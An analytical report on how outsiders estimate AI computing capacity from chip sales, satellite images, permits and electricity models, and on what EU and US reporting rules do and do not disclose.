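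Most of this capacity is still only planned. According to Newsroom America, Cleanview found 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. The combined 20.7 GW is at most 18% of Cleanview's own total and 12% of the 177 GW. Epoch AI estimated that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, so the planned 177 GW is nearly six times that amount.

Cleanview gives reasons for both doubt and confidence. Developers often pursue several sites while intending to build only one, and turbine makers quote delivery times of five to seven years. A Global Energy Monitor analysis cited by Truthout found that across all American gas projects, including those for the grid, two-thirds of developers had not named a turbine maker. But when Cleanview examined 46 data centres with on-site power plans, it identified specific equipment deals at about two-thirds of them. An equipment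 order or a construction permit is much better evidence than a press release, so a forecaster could reasonably count the 20.7 GW as likely and heavily discount the rest.

The operating total also seems to have risen quickly. Khaleej Times reported 2 GW online in August, most of it at xAI's sites, compared with 4.9 GW in the later count. Part of that increase may come from a change in what Cleanview included.

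### What power deals reveal about computing

Physical supply often reveals where a company will build. Amazon's Texas plant received air-pollution permits in January 2026, Amazon received construction permits in early August, and satellite images then showed crews clearing the land. Cleanview used these records to link the plant to Amazon and confirmed the link with the company. Permits also explain some locations. Developers often put gas plants just outside areas with strict air-quality rules, and four planned projects sit within a few miles of such an area around Dallas and Fort Worth, according to Better Data Center Project's *Where is “Bring Your Own Power” being built?* (2026). A financial PPA doesn't reveal where a data centre will be, because the plant and the data centre need not share a grid.

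Power plants' start dates give limited evidence of when a site's computing will arrive. A site that depends on one plant cannot run at full capacity before that plant does, so the dates for Meta's gas plants in Louisiana suggest that most of the site's computing will arrive in 2028 or later. A site with a grid connection or temporary generators could start earlier. The start dates of reactors due in the 2030s are almost no help in estimating computing capacity this decade.

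The agreements rarely identify AI as the use for the power. Susquehanna's 1.92 GW could supply a site with about 940,000 accelerators, assuming a peak PUE of 1.2 and the 1.7 kW per accelerator used earlier. It could equally supply ordinary cloud servers, and a supply contract does not specify the mix.

Even when a site is clearly for AI, the size of its power plant can be a poor guide to its power demand. OpenAI's Abilene campus has a demand of 1.2 GW, according to Truthout, but its gas permit covers only 360 MW because the grid also supplies the site. An estimate based on the permit would miss 70% of the demand. At a site with no grid connection, an estimate based on the plant's size would be too high, because the operator needs spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance.

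## Outside estimates of AI capacity

Researchers outside the companies estimate AI capacity in three main ways. They divide manufacturers' chip sales among buyers, inspect data-centre sites, or model how much electricity servers use.

| Method | Inputs | Result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers' revenue, prices, each customer's share | Computing power each company owns | Customers' shares |
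| Sites | Satellite images, permits, utility filings | Power capacity of each site | Undiscovered sites, misread equipment |
| Electricity models | Server shipments, power per server, PUE | Electricity used by AI servers | How heavily operators run them |

### Dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power but does not publish how much each hyperscaler buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts from an estimate of Nvidia's total chip sales and then estimates each customer's share.

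The starting point is Nvidia's disclosures to investors about its biggest customers. In the quarters that ended in January and July 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, it attributed slightly over half to "hyperscalers", a group of five that also includes Meta. Epoch estimates that the five companies' combined share fell from about 60% to about 53% over this period, even though Nvidia's two figures are similar.

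Even Nvidia has to estimate these shares, because it sells many of its chips to server makers such as Dell. It uses purchase orders, product specifications and other records to work out who the final customer is.

Epoch then uses analysts' figures to divide the revenue among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue, twice the share of any other customer. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, about twice Meta's 224,000.

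Bloomberg's percentages are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming chips. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of the total in 2024, so Epoch converts the shares:

**share of data-centre revenue = share of total revenue ÷ 0.88**

Microsoft's 19% becomes about 21%. The conversion assumes that hyperscalers buy none of Nvidia's other products.

Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024, so Epoch checks them against later capex. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capex than in 2024. That seems unlikely for a company whose AI spending was growing fast, so Epoch raised Meta's share to about 13%. It left Microsoft's at 21%.

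| Company | Share of Nvidia's total revenue, 2024 | Share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share of data-centre revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.5% | 11% | About 13% |
| Amazon | 7% | 8% | About 9% |
| Google | 7% | 8% | About 9% |
| Oracle | Not available | About 5% | 7–8% |

The adjustment for Meta is based on judgement rather than measurement. When Epoch tried to calculate Nvidia purchases directly from capex, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. It considers these results compatible with the shares in the table, but using them instead would lower its estimate of each company's 2025 Nvidia purchases by about 15%.

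Oracle's share is the least certain of the five because few analysts cover the company. Epoch checked the share against Oracle's Abilene site. A share of 7–8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025, and Epoch estimated that Abilene had about 250,000 installed by September. It is plausible that about half of Oracle's purchases went to Abilene, its largest project.

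Hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less per server than smaller cloud firms, so Epoch assigns them 3–6% more chips than their share of revenue implies. If Nvidia sold a million accelerators outside China in a quarter, Microsoft's 21% share of revenue would correspond to about 218,000 of them after a 4% adjustment.

### How the ranges arise

Epoch does not know any of these inputs exactly, so it runs a simulation. It draws a random value for each input from a range it considers plausible, calculates the number of chips, and repeats the process many times. It reports the median result as its main estimate and uses the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of a range that it gives a 90% chance of containing the true value.

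Epoch AI warns that overlapping ranges can mislead. Suppose Nvidia sold between 8 and 12 million chips, company A bought 20–22% of them, and company B bought 15–17%. A would have 1.6–2.6 million chips and B would have 1.2–2.0 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more chips in every case because both companies' shares are of the same uncertain total.

The ranges also cannot account for mistakes in the calculation itself. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data, Epoch found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The error had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total.

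### Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips

Google's TPUs need a different calculation because Google designs them for itself and Broadcom supplies them. According to its *Methodology* for chip sales, Epoch AI estimates Google's TPU spending from Broadcom's remarks to investors and from press reports. It then divides that spending by an estimated price per chip, which it calculates from component costs and Broadcom's profit margin.

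Epoch's current range for the gross margin is 50% to 65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%, so the same spending would buy 43% more chips at the lower price.

Estimates of computing power also depend on the assumed mix of chip models. In January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI concluded that Google had moved to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had assumed. The *Changelog* (2026) for Epoch's sales data shows that this revision, together with lower assumed margins, raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, although the estimated number of chips rose by only about 5%.

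For AMD chips, Epoch relies mainly on Omdia's breakdown of 2024 sales, which attributed about half the sales of AMD's leading AI chip to Meta. Epoch had so little evidence for 2025 that it let Meta's share vary from 30% to 60%. This uncertainty noticeably affects Epoch's estimate of Meta's total computing power, because AMD chips make up about a fifth of it.

Amazon's Trainium chips are easier to assign to an owner because Epoch knows of no direct sales to outside customers, but the number of chips was uncertain until Amazon published a figure.

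### Ownership at the end of 2025

The table gives Epoch's estimates in H100-equivalents. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from a press report on Epoch's data, reposted by longform.social. The report did not include ranges.

| Owner | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | Not reported |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | Not reported |
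| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | Not reported |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 |
| xAI | About 550,000 | Not reported |

CoreWeave's range is much narrower than Google's or Meta's because CoreWeave has published both chip counts and power capacity.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch later estimated at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Epoch cannot fully break down who owns roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power, though many of the owners are specialised AI cloud firms.

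Some of the chips that have been sold are also not yet running. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker, before the chips are assembled into servers and installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and operation. The gap is large because sales were growing so fast that the most recent quarter made up a big part of the total.

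Estimates of how much computing an AI developer inside a larger company can use are even less certain. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing went to its cloud business in 2025. Some of that half runs Gemini, which Google DeepMind develops, and some of the other half ranks adverts, so Epoch AI had to estimate DeepMind's share of each. For Meta, it estimated how much computing went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division, and how much went to recommending posts and adverts.

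| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 4.98 million | 2.31 million |
| Running | 3.42 million (2.62–4.55) | 1.72 million (1.31–2.29) |
| Available to the AI developer | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) |

Meta's last figure includes about 90,000 H100-equivalents that it may have rented from other companies. The high estimate of the chips Google owns is 1.4 times the low estimate, but for DeepMind the high estimate is 2.5 times the low one. Most of the extra uncertainty is about how Google divides its chips internally, which outsiders can't learn from chip makers' accounts.

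### Estimating power from satellite images and permits

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers hub, now called AI Data Centers, starts from individual sites. According to the hub's *Methodology*, researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements or satellite images. They distinguish data centers from warehouses by their outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations.

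The cooling equipment gives the power estimate. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling has to be large enough to remove it. Epoch counts the cooling units, measures the fans, and estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At Colossus 2, for example, Epoch counted 121 chillers in September 2025 and concluded that they could support about 200 MW, or roughly 1.7 MW each.

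Documents provide details that images cannot show. Data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. A site with 60 generators of 3 MW each, for instance, has 180 MW of backup capacity. Operators often size the backup to match the site's peak demand, but some of the largest AI sites have much less backup. Applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Grid operators and utilities publish notices of large new customers, which can show a site's expected demand before construction starts.

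Researchers then compare the sources. Epoch used six for the Abilene site, including the substations, cooling and gas turbines, and got estimates of 139 to 190 MW of site power per building. It settled on 147 MW. Eight such buildings would need about 1.2 GW, which matches the demand Truthout reported for the campus.

Dated images can also show when a site added capacity, which company totals rarely do. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site had 398 MW of IT power in June 2025, 626 MW in December and 910 MW in March 2026.

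### How far to trust the site estimates

Epoch's cooling estimates have ranged from 77% to 118% of the figures it could check them against. It had used some of those figures to adjust its model, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 500 MW, that means a true value between about 360 and 700 MW.

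Misidentifying the equipment can cause bigger errors. Epoch's model gave 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building at Fairwater in Wisconsin because researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed the mistake because the result was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres pose another problem because they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious fans outside.

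Estimates based on satellite images are hard for outsiders to reproduce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells access to its own satellite-based model and does not publish it.

Satellite images can be more current than official records, because a site can expand faster than the records are updated. In April 2026, campaign groups suing xAI believed it had 33 gas turbines at the plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers Colossus 2. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The number of turbines gives little indication of the number of chips.

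The biggest limitation of a world total is that researchers have not found every site. Epoch estimates that its hub covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30–79%. If the hub's 15.7 GW of IT power were the same share of the world's AI power capacity, the world total would be 34 GW, with a range of 20–52 GW. The hub mostly covers large American sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it omits many data centres below 100 MW.

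The hub's estimate of computing power is also not fully independent of the chip-sales method. When Epoch does not know which chips a site uses, it assumes the mix that the company appears to have been buying one quarter earlier, based on Epoch's ownership data. A mistake in the ownership data can therefore affect the site estimates. The power estimates based on cooling equipment do not have this problem.

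### Cleanview's count of Amazon data centres

Cleanview applied a similar approach to Amazon. It read hundreds of utility filings, air permits, county records and grid-connection studies, and found 825 data centres on 149 campuses in the United States, including planned ones. Its data include the location, status, floor area and power capacity of each.

By Cleanview's count, Amazon had 7.4 GW of operating capacity in the United States when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and has nearly doubled it since. That suggests about 14 GW, which is compatible with Amazon's own statements, since they implied at least 7.6 GW worldwide in October 2025.

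Cleanview also found that Amazon had 69% more capacity than Microsoft, which would put Microsoft at roughly 8 GW in the United States. Bloomberg reported about 12 GW for Microsoft worldwide. Both figures can be right if about two-thirds of Microsoft's capacity is in the United States.

Another 44 GW was under development. The count covers ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, so it is more useful for checking Amazon's total power than for estimating its accelerators.

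### Electricity models

The IEA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimate electricity use from the number of servers. They add up shipments over several years, remove the servers that operators have probably retired, and multiply what remains by the average power each type draws:

**yearly energy = servers in use × average power per server × 8,760 hours × PUE**

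They count servers with accelerators separately, which makes it possible to produce an estimate for AI. This is the chip-type rule described earlier, so the estimate includes accelerators used to rank adverts.

In its December 2024 report, the Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. AI servers used more than 40 TWh of that, up from less than 2 TWh in 2017. The report projected that all American data centres would use 325–580 TWh in 2028. The range is wide mainly because it is hard to predict GPU shipments and how operators will run and cool the servers.

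The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. Its April 2025 report projected 945 TWh for 2030, with accelerated servers' use growing 30% a year and accounting for almost half of the increase from 2024. Those figures imply that accelerated servers used roughly 65 TWh in 2024. Growth of 30% would bring that to about 85 TWh in 2025, excluding cooling.

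Average power per server is the weakest input. Two servers with the same chips can use very different amounts of electricity if one trains a model around the clock and the other sits idle between user requests. Shipment data can also miss custom chips such as TPUs, which Google does not buy as finished servers from the usual makers.

### Comparing the methods

The chip-sales method gives a similar world total for 2025. Epoch estimated that all AI chips sold by the end of that year would need about 30 GW at full load. The rest of the calculation requires some assumptions:

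- If 80% of the chips were running, they needed about 24 GW at the end of the year.
- If that capacity had doubled steadily during 2025, it averaged 18 GW.
- At load factors of 0.6–0.8, the chips and their cooling used 95–126 TWh.
- Dividing by an average PUE of 1.3 leaves 73–97 TWh for computing equipment.

The IEA's implied 85 TWh falls in the middle of the chip-based range. If capacity had tripled during the year, as OpenAI's did, that range would be 65–86 TWh, which still just includes the IEA's figure. Both methods depend on chip shipments, so an error in the shipment figures could affect both. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the assumptions about power and use than for the shipment figures.

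For OpenAI, Epoch could compare two methods with less in common. One starts from the power capacity OpenAI disclosed and the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. The other uses OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending to estimate its spending rate at the end of the year, then divides that rate by the hourly rental price of an H100-equivalent.

| OpenAI's computing power (H100-equivalents) | From power | From spending |
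|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 | 506,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.64 million |
| Growth during 2025 | 4.5-fold | 3.2-fold |

The estimates for the end of 2025 differ by only 6%, but the growth rates differ widely because the estimates for a year earlier are further apart. The close match is therefore better evidence for the current level than for the trend. Epoch prefers the power-based figures because yearly spending does not show how fast OpenAI was spending in December.

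The methods' results differ more for Anthropic. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it probably paid less for Trainium chips and TPUs than OpenAI paid for Nvidia chips. Epoch used the power figure to estimate that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 0.84–1.72 million.

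Data on individual sites give some support to that estimate. Epoch attributes 500,000–700,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic at two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi. Anthropic was also renting Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above a million is plausible, but no outside group has counted the rest.

### When company disclosures tested the estimates

CoreWeave's prospectus provided one of the best tests of outside estimates because it gave both the number of GPUs and the megawatts in use at the end of 2023 and 2024. During 2024 the company added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per added GPU. Epoch's estimate from server specifications was 1,454 watts, about 1% lower.

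That match also suggests that CoreWeave's capacity figures very probably refer to IT load rather than total site power. If the 290 MW had been site power at a PUE of 1.4, only about 1,050 watts per GPU would have reached the computing equipment, less than an H100 server needs per GPU at full load. This favours the higher of the two estimates given earlier for CoreWeave's 1.7 GW, about 1 million accelerators.

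A second check compared Epoch's chip count for CoreWeave with the company's revenue. At typical rental prices and 80% use, those chips would have brought in $4.9 billion in 2025. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

Amazon's disclosure had the opposite result. Epoch AI had estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on what it could see of Project Rainier, Amazon's programme of data centres for Anthropic. In March 2026, after Amazon disclosed its own figures, Epoch cut the estimate to about 1.4 million. The 1.1 million chips it removed would have equalled about 720,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the total computing capacity Epoch now attributes to Amazon.

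Oracle corrected a site estimate in the same way. Epoch AI had assumed that Abilene reached about 600 MW on 1 April 2026, but a post by Oracle later that month implied that only 200 MW was running, according to Epoch's *Changelog* (2026) for the data-centre hub. Epoch then expected 600 MW by late May, but its *AI data centers updates* (2026) shows the site still listed at 421 MW in late October. Epoch revised that to 618 MW on 28 October and recorded 824 MW four days later. Images from above showed the buildings and cooling throughout, but they could not show whether the computers inside were switched on.

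Company documents supported a satellite-based estimate of Colossus 2's capacity over a claim by chief executive Elon Musk. Musk announced on 17 January 2026 that the site was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling. SpaceX's prospectus later described the site's first cluster as having about 210 MW of compute power and its second as having 220 MW.

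Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) concludes from the chip counts that "compute power" means the power of the GPU servers without the wider network, so it adds 14% to get IT load. It dates the first cluster to October 2025 and the second to April 2026, and so estimates that the site had 239 MW of IT power when Musk made his announcement. Epoch revised its page after SpaceX filed the prospectus, so the close match between the 200 MW Epoch calculated from the chillers and SpaceX's 210 MW is not a blind test. The 350 MW cooling figure is a better test because it was public months before the filing. Epoch estimates that the site was still slightly short of a gigawatt in mid-June.

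## Reporting that governments require

By December 2026 the European Union and several American authorities required companies to report figures they prefer to keep private, but outsiders could not use the published results to calculate any company's AI capacity for the current year. Most of these rules produce totals for many companies combined, and none makes public how many accelerators a company has.

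| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who reports, and to whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | In force | Data centres of 500 kW or more, to a European database | Aggregates for the EU and each country |
| EU AI Act | In force | Makers of general-purpose AI models, to the EU's AI Office on request | No compute or energy figures |
| US data-centre survey (Form EIA-872) | Proposed | Data centres of 1 MW or more, to the Energy Information Administration | National statistics |
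| US utility survey (Form EIA-861) | New law requires changes | Utilities, to the same agency | Figures for each utility; data-centre part not yet designed |
| Texas audit | Nearly complete | More than 400 projects, to the state's main grid operator | Totals, plus answers from projects that agree |
| California's SB 253 | First reports due August 2026 | Companies with revenue above $1 billion, to the state's air regulator | Company-wide emissions |
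| US securities regulator's climate rule | Never took effect | Listed companies, in their filings | Nothing |
| 2023 US executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | Holders of very large computing clusters, to the Commerce Department | Nothing |

### The European data-centre scheme

The EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023 and introduced what the European Commission calls "mandatory public reporting requirements" for data centres above 500 kW. At 1.7 kW of IT power per accelerator, 500 kW supports fewer than 300 accelerators, so the requirements cover any AI site large enough to matter to a forecast.

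Operators report once a year on the previous calendar year. A 2024 regulation lists the figures they must supply, which include:

- installed IT power;
- total energy use, and the part that computing equipment uses;
- water use, reused heat and renewable energy;
- server capacity, storage capacity and data traffic.

The first two items would remove much of the guesswork in outside estimates. Suppose a site reports 100 MW of installed IT power and 600 GWh of electricity used in a year, of which 500 GWh went to computing equipment. Those figures give a PUE of 1.2 and show that its computers drew 57% of their maximum power on average. If such figures were available for every Microsoft site, nobody would need to infer the company's load factor from a disputed press report about its capacity. But the form has no field for accelerators, so the 100 MW could be powering anywhere from zero to 59,000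 of them.

The public doesn't see the figures for individual sites. The directive requires operators to publish their data except where trade secrets or confidentiality rules apply, but the 2024 regulation makes each site's figures in the database confidential. Only data aggregated at EU and national level is published, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a page by EUDCA, the European data-centre industry's association. The European Commission presents these aggregates in an online dashboard.

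Many operators also failed to report. About 770 facilities, roughly 36% of the more than 2,000 eligible, took part in the first round in 2024, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The 87% in that title covers only the facilities that reported. Low compliance is a worse problem for trends than for a single year. If 1,000 similar sites reported in the next round, total reported electricity use would rise by about 30% even if no one had installed a new server. EY's *First Technical Report* (2025), prepared for the Commission, assessed the quality and completeness of the first submissions as well as the sites' efficiency.

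The Commission has since drafted a rating scheme that would disclose some information about individual sites. The European database would automatically issue an electronic label for each rated data centre, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils energy rating scheme for data centres amid rise in emissions* (2026). In its call for feedback, the European Commission (2026) expected the ratings to make data centres in the same region easier to compare and planned to adopt the regulation in the second quarter of 2026. Labels may help customers choose a supplier, but they could not tell from a good efficiency rating whether a site's capacity is 5 MW or 500 MW.

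Even complete, public European data would leave out most of a large American company's computing. The largest known AI sites are in the United States, which accounted for 45% of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2024, according to *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026).

### Ireland's electricity meters

Ireland's government gets a complete total for data centres' electricity use without asking the operators to report it. Its Central Statistics Office uses meter readings that the electricity network collects for billing. The office found that data centres used 6,969 GWh in 2024, or 22% of the country's metered electricity, which is an average draw of about 0.8 GW.

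A report criticised Ireland for struggling to set up the systems needed to collate data-centre information for the European scheme, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems' to collate data centre*. The government department responsible welcomed the report and said it was discussing improvements with the industry and the Commission.

Ireland's metered total for data-centre electricity use is probably the most useful official figure any country publishes on data-centre growth. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all run large data centres in Ireland, but the statistics office does not break the total down by company or separate AI from other computing.

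### The AI Act's documentation

The EU's AI Act regulates models rather than buildings. Makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. The documentation must include the computation used for training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Under a voluntary code that accompanies the Act, makers should also report a benchmarked amount of computation for running the model, as Tanner and colleagues note. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from the Act's documentation requirements unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

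A regulator with these figures could estimate the number of chips behind a training run. Take the earlier example of a model that needed 5 × 10²⁶ operations and 90 days:

- The chips averaged 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.
- At the H100's maximum 8-bit speed, that is the work of about 32,500 H100-equivalents, which is the minimum.
- At 40% of maximum speed, it is the 81,000 calculated earlier.

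Energy use could then show which number is more accurate, since busy chips draw close to full power even when they calculate well below their maximum speed. If the run used 300 GWh, it drew 139 MW on average. Each H100 accounts for about 1.74 kW at the site, assuming a PUE of 1.2, so roughly 80,000 of them would have been running. This check only works if the developer measured the energy. The Act lets developers that don't know their energy use estimate it from the computing resources used, and such an estimate can't independently confirm either number.

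None of this reaches the public. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not their computation or energy use. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and it requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Outsiders may learn from the list that a model crossed the threshold, but a model just above it and one trained with a hundred times more computation would both qualify.

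California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but likewise does not require them to publish how many operations they used.

Even if published, the full documentation would not show a company's total capacity, because it covers only the chips used to train one model. The 81,000 H100-equivalents in the example are less than 5% of the 1.74 million that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025.

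### The American data-centre survey

In July 2026, Boris Gamazaychikov of Sustainable AI Group told Axios that he did not expect regulation soon. The United States took two steps within the next five months, but neither has produced data yet.

On 27 November the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, proposed Form EIA-872, an annual survey of every American data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about 8.7 hours. The survey would cover energy use and the physical and operating characteristics that affect it. The agency is taking comments until 26 January 2027 and plans to collect 2026 data later in 2027.

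The threshold specifies IT capacity, which makes it more precise than most gigawatt figures from executives. A site can be a standalone building, a clearly separated area within a building, or a campus whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the proposal. EIA probably intends many campuses to each file as one site, since 1,400 responses are expected for the whole country and Cleanview counts more than 800 built or planned data centres for Amazon alone.

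Earlier surveys show why it matters whether companies have to answer. In a pilot study that EIA reported on in 2021, nine of the 50 facilities approached responded, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In 2024 the agency used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners but stopped after two companies sued, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*.

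EIA then returned to voluntary pilots. In March 2026, it identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one site (EIA, 2026). In an April letter to senators, EIA described the pilots as preparation for a mandatory survey. According to Voltgrid News, the November notice does not specify whether the new survey will be mandatory. The notice also does not list the survey's questions.

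EIA appears to have the legal power to make responses mandatory. A senators' letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cites a 1974 law that lets EIA require data from facilities with major energy consumption. The senators also recommended making the responses public, but EIA proposes to publish only aggregates, under a 2018 law that protects the confidentiality of statistical surveys.

That choice alone rules out figures for individual companies. It could also limit the aggregates, because statistical agencies commonly withhold a total when one or two respondents account for most of it. A few hyperscalers dominate AI computing, so a table of AI sites by state might have many blanks.

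A national total of reported use could still be valuable as a check on the Berkeley laboratory's modelled estimate for American data centres. To check the AI part of that estimate, EIA's survey would have to ask about accelerators or AI work. The pilots covered "server metrics", which might include accelerators. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) calls on Congress to go further and require separate figures for training models and running them.

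### Asking utilities instead

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). 商傳媒 reports that the law requires the US Energy Information Administration to revise Form 861, its annual survey of electric utilities, to cover computing sites.

This change has attracted less attention than the new survey, but outsiders could learn more from it. Utilities must already file Form 861, they know how much electricity they sell to each customer, and EIA publishes the results for each utility. If one company runs the only large data centre in a small utility's territory, a published figure for data-centre sales there would be close to that company's own use. In Northern Virginia, where many companies buy from the same utility, such a figure would reveal little about any of them.

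The usefulness of the figures will depend on the form, which EIA has not yet designed in full. According to The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), the September version of the bill defined a "data center entity" broadly enough to include AI, cloud computing, data hosting and cryptocurrency mining. If EIA uses that definition as a single category, the figures would not distinguish a Bitcoin mine from a cluster training a language model. Sales figures would also omit electricity from a data centre's own gas turbines, which supply some of the largest AI sites.

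### High compliance in Texas, little disclosure

On a directive from Governor Greg Abbott, Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions to the developers of over 400 data-centre projects. The questions covered energy, water, tax breaks and effects on nearby communities. By early December, 95% of the projects had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

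ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential and publish only totals. It later asked developers for permission to release each project's energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. By 3 December, the developers of only six projects, at most 1.5% of the total, had indicated they were open to this.

ERCOT thought developers were reluctant partly because they were concerned about revealing exact locations, so it offered to publish the county instead. It refused to let them choose which of the other answers to release. The offer may raise the number, since the six responses came before it. But the projects that agree will be a self-selected group, and ERCOT will not name those that decline, which limits the data's use for estimating AI capacity. The audit also includes unbuilt projects, so its total will combine operating and planned capacity.

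In Europe, by contrast, about a third of eligible sites reported. Texas solved the compliance problem in less than a year, but researchers outside the government have gained little from it.

### Emissions rules in California and Washington

California's SB 253 requires any company that does business in the state and has more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report its worldwide emissions under its own name, including emissions from purchased electricity. The state's air regulator set 10 August 2026 as the first deadline and said that for that round it would accept whatever emissions data companies already had.

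The law adds little to what hyperscalers disclose, because they already publish their emissions. It follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, so it doesn't require companies to report electricity use in megawatt-hours. Outsiders could roughly estimate electricity use from location-based emissions, but the estimate would cover the whole company, not just its AI.

A state could require much more. Legislative text in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* would require data-centre owners to report monthly to an energy commission, with a reporting threshold of 500 kW of IT capacity. Monthly figures for a known site would show servers coming into use with little delay. The text defines power and water efficiency measures for the whole site, so estimating AI capacity would again require knowing what the site was used for.

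The federal climate rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in March 2024, was weaker than California's law and never took effect. It would have required large listed companies to disclose their direct emissions and those from purchased energy, but only if the amounts were material to investors. The commission suspended the rule within weeks, after opponents sued, and voted in March 2025 to stop defending it in court. Forecasters would have learned little from the rule's disclosures that was not already in environmental reports.

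### The executive order on computing clusters

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the only American rule that directly called for disclosure of computing power. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power.

The order set an initial threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for machines in a single data centre linked by a fast network. In the units used here, the conversion is:

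**10²⁰ ÷ 1,979 trillion = about 50,500 H100-equivalents**

A cluster at the threshold was exceptionally large in 2023. It would need about 73 MW of IT power with H100s, or about 42 MW with Nvidia's newer GB200s. Oracle's Abilene site, at 824 MW, is roughly 20 times the GB200 figure, so by 2026 the threshold would have covered every major AI site in the country.

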